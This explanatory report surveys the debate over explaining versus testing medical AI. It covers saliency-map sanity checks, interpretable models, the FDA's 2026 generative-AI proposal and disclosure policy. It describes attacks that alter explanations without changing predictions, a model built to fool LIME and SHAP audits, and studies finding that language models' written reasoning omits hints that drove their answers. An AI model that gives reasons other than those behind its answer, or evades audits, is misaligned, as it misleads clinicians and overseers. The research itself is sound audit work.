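If a doctor follows bad advice from an AI system, or overrules good advice, a court may have to decide whether the doctor acted reasonably. Amann and colleagues worry that doctors who can't see the reasons for a recommendation will follow it simply to avoid blame. On this argument, the doctor needs an explanation of the individual result before acting on it, and the hospital needs a record of how the system reached it in case of a later dispute. Amann and colleagues concede that doctors will rarely have time to investigate in depth why they disagree with the system.

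For *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 patients and 64 staff in Norwegian clinical neurophysiology, which tests nerve and brain function. They found that 54 percent of patients and 70 percent of staff were concerned about uncertainty over who is responsible when something goes wrong. Half of the patients feared that staff would not understand the system well enough, and 65 percent feared that staff would rely on it too much. Only 11 percent of invited patients replied, so these figures may not be representative. They also show only that people want someone to be accountable, which an explanation on a screen may or may not achieve.

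### Detecting bias

A model trained on unrepresentative data can work badly for the groups the data left out. Amann and colleagues cite a medical algorithm that discriminated against people of colour. They argue that explanation methods can help detect such problems early by showing which inputs drive the predictions.

Detecting bias is mainly a task for developers and regulators, who need a global explanation of the model. Bias is a pattern across many patients, so a doctor who sees one explanation at a time may never notice it. Developers and regulators also need separate accuracy figures for each patient group. If the model uses a proxy for race, such as postcode, a ranking of its inputs can miss the discrimination, but separate figures would still show a difference in accuracy.

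### What developers, regulators, clinicians and patients need

The British regulator, the MHRA, runs a programme called the AI Airlock, which uses real products to work through regulatory problems. On 18 March 2025 it held an online workshop on explainability for experts from the health service, government, universities and industry. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises the discussion but is not formal policy.

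The participants agreed that different audiences need different explanations:

- Developers need to understand how their system works so that they can fix it.
- Regulators need proof that it is safe, and global explanations of its behaviour.
- Clinicians need local explanations, to judge whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice.
- Patients mostly don't want technical detail, but they do want a meaningful account of how a decision about their health came about.

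Participants also warned against explaining too much. Information overload can reduce a user's confidence, while too little information can lead to blind trust or misinterpretation. One argument was that limited knowledge can make users dangerously overconfident. The group favoured a short summary that users could expand.

The workshop used OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments, as its example. One model extracts information about the patient, and a second matches the patient to treatments. The system draws on sources such as national guidelines, clinical trials and lists of approved drugs, and uses language models for part of the work. Clinicians see charts and a series of steps leading to each recommendation. The developers have written an "explainability statement", a plain description of how the system works that they can adapt for different readers.

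Participants wanted the steps to show what the system had left out as well as what it had considered. A patient's social circumstances and preferences, for example, may not appear in the record. Participants also discussed SHAP, the attribution method described earlier, which can help developers check a model. Some were wary of giving it to clinicians, because the factors that matter statistically may not match clinical reasoning, and because SHAP itself needs explaining.

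### Catching errors before they reach a patient

Amann and colleagues distinguish between random errors, which come from noise in medical data, and systematic errors, which come from bias in the training data. They think explanations help mostly with systematic errors. If a recommendation surprises a doctor, a local explanation lets the doctor check whether the factors behind it make medical sense. Random errors are harder to identify, especially when the doctor and the system agree on the wrong answer.

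A later section covers trials with clinicians that test how well this works in practice. In the two best-known cases where looking inside a model exposed a fault, it was researchers, not clinicians, who examined the model.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which, like the deterioration score, uses a weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect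 model gives 1.

Another, less accurate system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

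An accuracy score could not expose this fault. Patients with asthma also survived more often in the test data, so rating them low-risk would have raised the model's score.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could correct it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers decided to proceed only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand. They never used the neural networks on patients, and they inferred the fault in them without observing it.

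Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log-odds, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs and can be drawn as a heat map. The original deterioration score is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

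The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can spot such a pattern in the curves and delete or redraw it.

### Markings on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar public data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore get the right answer by recognising where an image came from. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on X-rays from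 the Valencia region of Spain.

Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows, and the markers radiographers use to label left and right. To test the markers' influence, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. Adding a marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

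Testing at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that such tests can miss shortcuts that work everywhere. For example, a network can often tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. If more men than women have the disease at every hospital, a network that partly relies on sex could still pass an external test. The researchers conclude that "explainable AI should be seen as a prerequisite to clinical deployment".

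*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and that more data does not necessarily solve it. Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers built models that each search for one type of shortcut. They found that sharpness and contrast predicted the labels in one popular public dataset, but not in three curated by medical professionals.

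The people who found the asthma and X-ray faults had full access to models that they or their colleagues had trained. Both cases therefore support letting developers and regulators inspect a model closely, and neither required publishing its internals. A radiologist might also have become suspicious after seeing a saliency map highlight a marker in the corner of the X-ray, but neither case tested this.

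### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The asthma rule came to light in a model that people could read, without a post-hoc explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in general, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

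Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they must be wrong some of the time. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a user cannot tell which explanations belong to the other 10 percent. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while giving the wrong reasons. ProPublica built a simple model that included race to approximate COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but Rudin says COMPAS may have depended only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

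Saliency maps, she adds, show only which parts of an image a network relies on. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute."

Simple models with few inputs also leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 items of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). With three inputs, the figure would be about 3 percent.

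Amann and colleagues accept that inherently interpretable models provide more accurate explanations, but they think approximate explanations still have some value. A SHAP attribution, for example, is meant to summarise a model rather than replace it, and a summary can be incomplete without being false. Rudin would call it a "summary of predictions" so that nobody mistakes it for the model's reasoning.

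Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

The stricter rule would have much effect only if equally accurate interpretable models were common, and Rudin expects them to be. When data are limited, many different models usually fit about equally well. She calls these models the "Rashomon set", and the larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Noisy data tend to make the set larger, which is encouraging for medicine, where similar patients often have different outcomes. But the argument shows only that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist, and finding it can take a lot of computing and expertise.

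### The accuracy cost on tabular data

Rudin makes her strongest claim about tabular data, in which each row might be a patient and each column a named measurement. Caruana and colleagues' results support her. On the pneumonia data, their readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. Both methods had an AUC of 0.78 when predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

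More recent studies find that readable models are sometimes slightly less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900, so the opaque model would correctly rank about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case. Contrary to Rudin, the paper recommends keeping the more accurate model and explaining it afterwards, because this loses little of what the readable model would have shown.

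How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model depends on the data. Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, but they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Newer designs may reduce this loss. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched opaque models on some datasets and was slightly less accurate on others.

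Opaque models have also improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets from many fields. Boosted trees still did well, but neural networks had caught up with them when given more computing time. Networks pretrained on many other tables did best on small datasets.

*TabAbax* (2026) reports that pretrained networks led the same benchmark by October 2026, and that LightGBM, a form of boosted trees, ranked only 25th of 99 methods. Studies that compare interpretable models only with boosted trees may therefore underestimate how much accuracy interpretable models now give up. However, the ranking reflects how often each model beats the others, not by how much, so some of the gaps may be too small to matter to a patient. It is also unclear how far the new models' lead carries over to medicine, since *TabAbax* cautions that its own model may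 do less well on noisy data with weak patterns, which describes many clinical datasets.

Developers also have to choose among interpretable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For classification, which includes most yes-or-no diagnoses, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. A hospital therefore can't rule out interpretable models after trying just one. The study included no opaque models, so it did not measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using an interpretable model instead.

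Some models that researchers call interpretable are also hard to read. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a current version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that its curves and heat maps are often too irregular for an expert to check against existing knowledge. He proposes a model that adds up a few smooth, simple shapes. On 70,692 diabetes records, his model and ordinary logistic regression performed almost as well as the EBM, with AUCs of 0.824 and 0.825 against 0.831.

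The evidence supports Rudin's view that interpretable models often lose little accuracy on tabular data, but it doesn't show that they never lose any. It also supports her weaker rule, because the loss varies so much between datasets that buyers need to see the comparison for their own task.

### Images and language models

Most authorised medical AI analyses images, which are a harder test because a short list of weighted pixels would explain nothing. Rudin suggests "prototype networks" instead. During training, a special layer at the end of the network picks out typical parts of the training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network then classifies a new image by adding up how closely its parts resemble these prototypes, so the explanation is part of the calculation.

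Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they derive from. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her co-authors write that such techniques need not lose accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks.

A prototype network might have made the X-ray fault easier to find, because a radiologist looking through its prototypes could notice a left-or-right marker among them. But the layers before the prototypes are still an ordinary deep network, so a user can see which two image parts the network treats as similar, but not always why. Rudin's main example uses bird photographs, and the 2025 and 2026 comparisons above all use tabular data, so none of them shows whether a hospital could replace an opaque scan reader without losing accuracy.

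Rudin's proposal is less useful for language models, because the replacements she describes (rule lists, point scores and prototype networks) classify cases or estimate risks. None of them can summarise a record or draft a letter. Her stricter rule would ban a language model from those tasks only if an equally good interpretable system existed.

Developers can still make a language model's work easier to check. In a system like OncoFlow, the display can show each fact the model extracted and the part of the record it came from. A clinician can then verify the facts without knowing how the model found them, though this will not reveal facts the model missed.

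## The case for testing instead of explaining

Hospitals already use many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Some philosophers, lawyers and medical researchers conclude that clinical AI should meet the same standard as drugs. Its maker would have to show in well-run tests that it works, and explanations would be optional. Many also argue that post-hoc explanations often misdescribe the model, so requiring them would give doctors false confidence.

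### Medicines that work by unknown mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London developed the comparison with drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before researchers worked out its mechanism, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody is certain why it steadies patients' moods. London thinks doctors are right to prescribe such drugs as long as good evidence shows the drugs work. McCoy and colleagues apply similar reasoning to machine learning in *Believing in Black Boxes* (2021).

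London also argues that medical theories are too incomplete to be a reliable guide to what works. For example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predict sudden death, until a large American trial in the late 1980s found that two of the drugs raised the death rate. If plausible explanations can be this misleading, a rule that puts explainability ahead of accuracy could lead to deaths. London would rather have makers validate each system for a specific task and hospitals use it only for that task.

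The asthma rule is a problem for this view because an ordinary accuracy test could not have caught it. London's supporters can answer that the test measured the wrong thing. The model predicted who would die under the usual care, and the hospital would have used it to decide who needed that care. A trial that let the model choose whom to send home would have exposed the fault, but only by harming patients with asthma, whereas the readable model exposed it before anyone was harmed.

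Cinà and colleagues think drugs are the wrong comparison. AI seems closer to an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because it can fail in ways the operator has to know how to control. Unlike an aspirin tablet, which is the same in every hospital, an AI system can also become less reliable when its input data change, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. They add that medicine's tolerance of unexplained treatments may itself be a problem, since doctors should want to know why a treatment works.

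### The objections of Babic and Ghassemi

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object that many post-hoc explanations describe a second, simpler model, which the developer trains to imitate the original. A doctor who reads such an explanation may wrongly feel that they understand the original model. Two patients with nearly identical data can also get quite different explanations. Babic and colleagues want the FDA to focus on how well a system performs when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials where appropriate. They do not extend their objection to inherently interpretable models, which Rudin recommends.

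Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that even a correct saliency map shows where the network looked but not what it responded to there, so the doctor has to guess. In a lung, it might be a cloudy patch or just a texture produced by the scanner. Doctors tend to assume that the network saw what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore doubt that current methods can justify individual decisions, though they think the methods can help developers audit a model as a whole. They recommend thorough validation, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

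Both papers rely on the premise that post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful or too vague to use. Researchers have tested this mainly on saliency maps.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The researcher makes a saliency map from a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and makes the map again. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that describes the model should change a great deal. If the map looks much the same, it mostly reflects the image.

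The deterioration score shows how an explanation can fail this check and still look convincing. The example patient's attributions were 0.5 for age, 2.4 for lactate and 0.8 for heart rate. With random weights of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, they become −0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, so lactate hardly matters. A method that displayed only how far each input is from the average (1, 2 and 1 for this patient) would put lactate first, as a doctor might expect, but it would do so whatever the weights were.

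Adebayo and colleagues found a similar fault in some of the methods then in use. They scrambled image-recognition networks one layer at a time, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps changed as they should, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. The much crisper maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers were scrambled. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without learning anything from data.

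Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied the check to chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). They tested eight methods on networks that detect a collapsed lung or pneumonia. Five of the eight failed on the collapsed-lung images and two failed on the pneumonia images. They also checked whether the maps found the diseased area, and whether the maps stayed similar when the network was retrained or its architecture changed. Every method failed at least one of the checks.

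The retraining result is weaker evidence than the scrambling result, because two separately trained networks may rely on different parts of an image, in which case faithful maps of them would differ. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) also criticised the scrambling check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They argue that a partly scrambled network still passes on some of the original signal from the image, so even a faithful map should change only to a certain extent. The check can expose a method that ignores the model, but it is a poor way to rank other methods, and a method that passes may still be wrong.

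### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Arun and colleagues scored how well the highlighted pixels matched the areas that experts had marked as diseased, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a collapsed lung, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to locate it scored 0.596.

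Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2022). One group of radiologists outlined the abnormalities on a set of X-rays, and a second group marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. All seven methods located the abnormalities significantly less well than the second group. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but it trailed the radiologists most on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, where a doctor might most want help.

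A saliency map may disagree with a radiologist because it misdescribes the network, or because the network reached its answer from the wrong part of the image. These results therefore don't prove that saliency maps are unfaithful, though critics of explainable AI often cite them as proof. In the COVID-19 study described earlier, the maps highlighted markers at the edge of the X-ray. They would have scored badly against a radiologist's outline, but swapping the markers showed that the networks did respond to them. The comparisons do show that a doctor should not use a saliency map to find the disease, because a network trained to outline it does that better.

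### Disagreement between methods

Two explanation methods can also give different answers about the same model and the same patient. The version of the deterioration score with the extra term, 0.6 · lactate · heart rate, is enough to show this:

| Method | Age | Lactate | Heart rate | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Heart rate |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Lactate |
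| Resetting one input to the average and recording the fall in z | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | Lactate |

All of these figures are correct, but each method measures something different. The gradient measures how fast z would rise if an input rose slightly. With lactate already at 2, each extra unit of heart rate adds 0.8 + 0.6 · 2 = 2.0. Resetting an input measures how much z would fall without it, which counts the shared term of 1.2 twice, once for lactate and once for heart rate. SHAP splits that term evenly. A screen that shows the "main factor" would show heart rate or lactate depending on which method the developer had installed, and the doctor would probably not know there was a choice.

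In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six widely used explanation methods on several datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and in what order. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had met this problem in their own work. With no agreed way to settle it, the data scientists tended to use rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

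Cinà and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth for judging an explanation. This is largely right for a deep network but not quite true for the score in the table, whose formula is known. The three methods still differ on that score because the question of how much each input "contributed" is vague, and a better algorithm would not remove the disagreement. A maker could reduce the confusion by stating which quantity its display shows.

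### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

An attacker can alter an image so that the saliency map changes and the prediction does not. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed how in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019). Starting from an image x, a program searches for a nearly identical image x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

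Here h is the saliency map, t is the map the attacker wants, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The researchers could make the map show almost any pattern, including a line of text saying that someone had manipulated the explanation.

This works because a gradient map records slopes, meaning how steeply the model's output changes with each pixel. Small ripples in a road can tilt its surface while barely changing its height. A deep network's output has many similar ripples, so a tiny change to the image can alter the slopes a great deal and the output hardly at all. Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing the network made its maps harder to manipulate.

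In *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), Zhang, Chao and colleagues found that slight changes to a chest X-ray could alter either the saliency map or the prediction without altering the other. Radiologists struggled to tell which images the researchers had changed. Changes that altered only the prediction also worked on a company's commercial prototype, even though the researchers had no access to its internals. A doctor who took a normal-looking map as a sign that nothing was wrong would have been misled.

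A dishonest maker can mislead explanation methods more easily, since it controls the model. SHAP and a similar method called LIME run the model on many altered versions of a patient's record, and many of those versions are unrealistic, such as a newborn's heart rate combined with a 90-year-old's kidney function. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building a model that used a discriminatory rule on realistic records and a harmless rule on unrealistic ones. Because most of the altered records triggered the harmless rule, the explanations often listed race as irrelevant, although race alone decided the outcome for real people. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Cinà and colleagues point to a fix for SHAP, which is to keep unrealistic records out of its calculation.

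A regulator therefore cannot treat a maker's own attributions as proof that a model is fair. Comparing the model's accuracy across groups of real patients would expose Slack and colleagues' trick, because the model would have to use its discriminatory rule on those patients.

### Language models' stated reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before or after it answers, and the result often reads like a good clinical note. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by changing something expected to affect the answer and checking whether the written reasons reflect it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models of the time then chose A more often but gave other reasons for doing so.

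Models that reason at length before answering mention such influences more often, but in 2025 they still usually failed to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favours one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The questions covered general and scientific knowledge, and both companies have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the products of late 2026.

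In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues tested whether explanations of answers to medical questions cited the facts that had influenced those answers. They had a language model rewrite each patient's case with one fact changed, such as a symptom or a test result, and measured how much the answer changed. Some explanations were misleading about which clinical evidence had influenced the answer. A doctor could confirm that every fact in such an explanation was true of the patient and still not learn what drove the recommendation.

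*Faithful or Just Plausible?* reports similar problems in three commercial models that people consult for medical advice. The models often used a hint without acknowledging it, and removing steps from their written reasoning often left the answer unchanged. The hint results are stronger evidence, because an answer can stay the same without one reasoning step if the model had other good grounds for it, just as a doctor might reach the same diagnosis without one of several tests.

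The evidence therefore supports the premise that post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful, though less evenly than the critics suggest. It is strongest for saliency methods that ignore the model's weights and for language models whose explanations omit a hint they used. It is weakest for attributions on a small set of named inputs, where the main problem is that different methods measure different things.

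### Better explanations, or better tests

Cinà and colleagues reply that every technology fails in some ways, and that users can work around the failures they know about. Researchers often misuse p-values, the standard measure of statistical significance, but nobody concludes that science should give up significance testing. They would train users, favour simple models where possible, and have developers report how uncertain an attribution is. They don't think regulators should require any particular method yet. A maker could choose a method but would have to justify the choice.

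They also call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy, because a hospital can demand both. How much explanation a hospital needs should depend on how the software is used. Software that reconstructs an image faster may need none, while a tool that predicts complications may need some so that doctors can judge the reasons behind a predicted risk. If the explanation shows that the tool treated a laboratory result as harmless, and the doctor finds that result worrying, the doctor has a reason to distrust this prediction, however accurate the tool is on average.

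Explanations can also prevent wasted trials. Trials are slow and expensive, they often enrol patients unlike those doctors usually treat, and their results can go out of date. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers use explanation methods to discard implausible models before a trial begins. This would have worked for the model that learned the asthma rule.

These replies do not justify a display that ignores the model's weights. Ghassemi and colleagues object only to current methods and accept some uses of explanation by developers. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a doctor at the bedside should see an explanation at all. That depends on whether the explanation improves decisions, which trials with clinicians can measure.

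### How much testing takes place

London's comparison depends on AI systems going through something like a drug trial. Lunde (2026) searched a public trial register and the medical literature for such trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
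| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62 percent) were observational, with small groups of similar patients and little analysis of subgroups. Lunde blames misaligned financial incentives, the logistical difficulty of running trials at several centres, and the FDA's usual route to market, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

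Makers may still have tested the other 1,354 devices. They give the FDA accuracy results that they never publish, and a search of this kind can miss studies that are unregistered or do not name the product. Patient outcomes are also a demanding standard for software that only sharpens an image. Even so, Lunde's review considerably weakens the argument from medicines. Doctors can accept lithium without knowing its mechanism because trials have shown what it does for patients, but for nearly all AI devices, no one has published that kind of evidence.

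Regulators would still have to introduce a policy of testing devices instead of explaining them. A lack of outcome trials does not by itself favour explanations, because a misleading saliency map would make a device with no outcome trial worse.

### The FDA's competency tests

On 18 August 2026, the FDA raised one such policy for discussion, for devices built on generative AI. The agency stresses that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy.

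The paper starts from the difficulty of testing chatbots by ordinary methods. A device that reads heart tracings accepts one kind of input and gives a few possible outputs, so its maker can test a representative sample, but a chatbot accepts anything a user types. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's view that this range may be too large for such testing to be practical. The agency also cites researchers who consider generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that regulators are moving past the point where they can see "completely under the hood".

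The FDA would assess devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors, who qualify by passing exams and working under supervision, without having seen every possible case. Testers would examine the product as the maker intends to sell it, because the language model inside may behave differently on its own.

The assessment would begin with benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of test cases without patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements in four groups:

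| Group | What testers would probe | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, admitting uncertainty | Reassuring a patient who needs urgent care, or obeying a malicious prompt |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, questioning, calculation, communication | Settling on a diagnosis too early, or giving a wrong dose in kidney disease |
| Generalisability | Consistency, and performance in different groups | Changing the answer when the user rephrases the question |
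| Agentic conduct | Carrying out a task of several steps | Taking an irreversible step without a human check |

None of the ten elements in this list covers whether the reasons a device gives are the ones that led to its answer. A device could pass with explanations that are fluent and accurate but don't reflect how it reached that answer. The list does include a security test, in which testers would use hostile prompts to try to push the device outside its task. They could do that without seeing the model's internals.

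After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", where the device runs in a working hospital but staff do not see its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

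The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A device that advises hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would need little evidence, while one that advises a change of insulin dose would need much more, even though both only give information. The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary for every device.

Whether a fault like the asthma rule is found depends heavily on the approach. Testing on past data would not reveal it. Shadow deployment would also miss it, because staff would keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care and the model's low risk scores would continue to prove accurate. Clinicians reviewing individual cases might well notice it. A prospective study would reveal it only if the device's advice could change a patient's care.

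Testing for rare errors also takes many cases. If a device makes no serious error in n independent test cases, its maker can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that serious errors happen less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 cases without one. Showing the same for a group that makes up 1 percent of patients would take about 300,000 cases drawn at random, unless the maker collected extra cases from that group.

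Testers also need a standard to measure against. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency is considering evaluating AI devices in a similar way to doctors. The FDA's suggested standards, quoted by Innolitics, are the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A device could match the median clinician but fall short of the panel, because a panel's agreed answer will often be better than a typical doctor's.

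### The comments on the proposal

The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rigorous testing but objects to the idea of general "competency". The Chamber, which represents device makers among others, wants makers to show how well a product does specific tasks, where it is unreliable and what uncertainty remains. It also asks for clear criteria for judging a device's risk, so that a small difference in how a maker describes a product does not lead to a much heavier burden.

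Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees less that is new in the proposal. She considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a maker should set the pass mark for a product that gives varying output and may keep changing. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

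The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. According to Lunde's figures, few makers have published results from patients even for devices already on the market, which may be another reason for caution.

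Someone also has to do the monitoring. Hospital and doctors' groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she also thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

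The FDA has left open whether it has the legal power to carry out all of this, and some legal experts have raised concerns about its authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

Even if regulators tested the finished product, they would still want to know what is inside it. Many generative devices will run on a language model that another company built and may update without warning, so earlier test results could stop being valid. The FDA has therefore suggested that the model's developer could voluntarily give it a confidential file, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the proposal.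 Innolitics reports that the file might include the architecture, the sources of the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

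## The case for limiting disclosure, and the case against relying on secrecy

A maker that can explain its model still has to decide who should receive the explanation. Some in the device industry would give sensitive technical details only to people who need them, because an attacker who learned those details could injure a patient. Many security engineers, however, think a system that is safe only while its design stays secret is not safe enough, because secrets get out.

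### Disclosure to those who need it

A mistaken disclosure about a medical device is unusually harmful because the weakness it reveals can be slow to fix. A hospital may keep a scanner for ten years or more, and the maker cannot always update the software quickly. If the weakness is in the model itself, the maker may have to retrain it, test it again and ask the regulator to authorise the new version. Publication also can't be undone, so when nobody knows how large the risk is, the maker has a reason to wait before releasing details.

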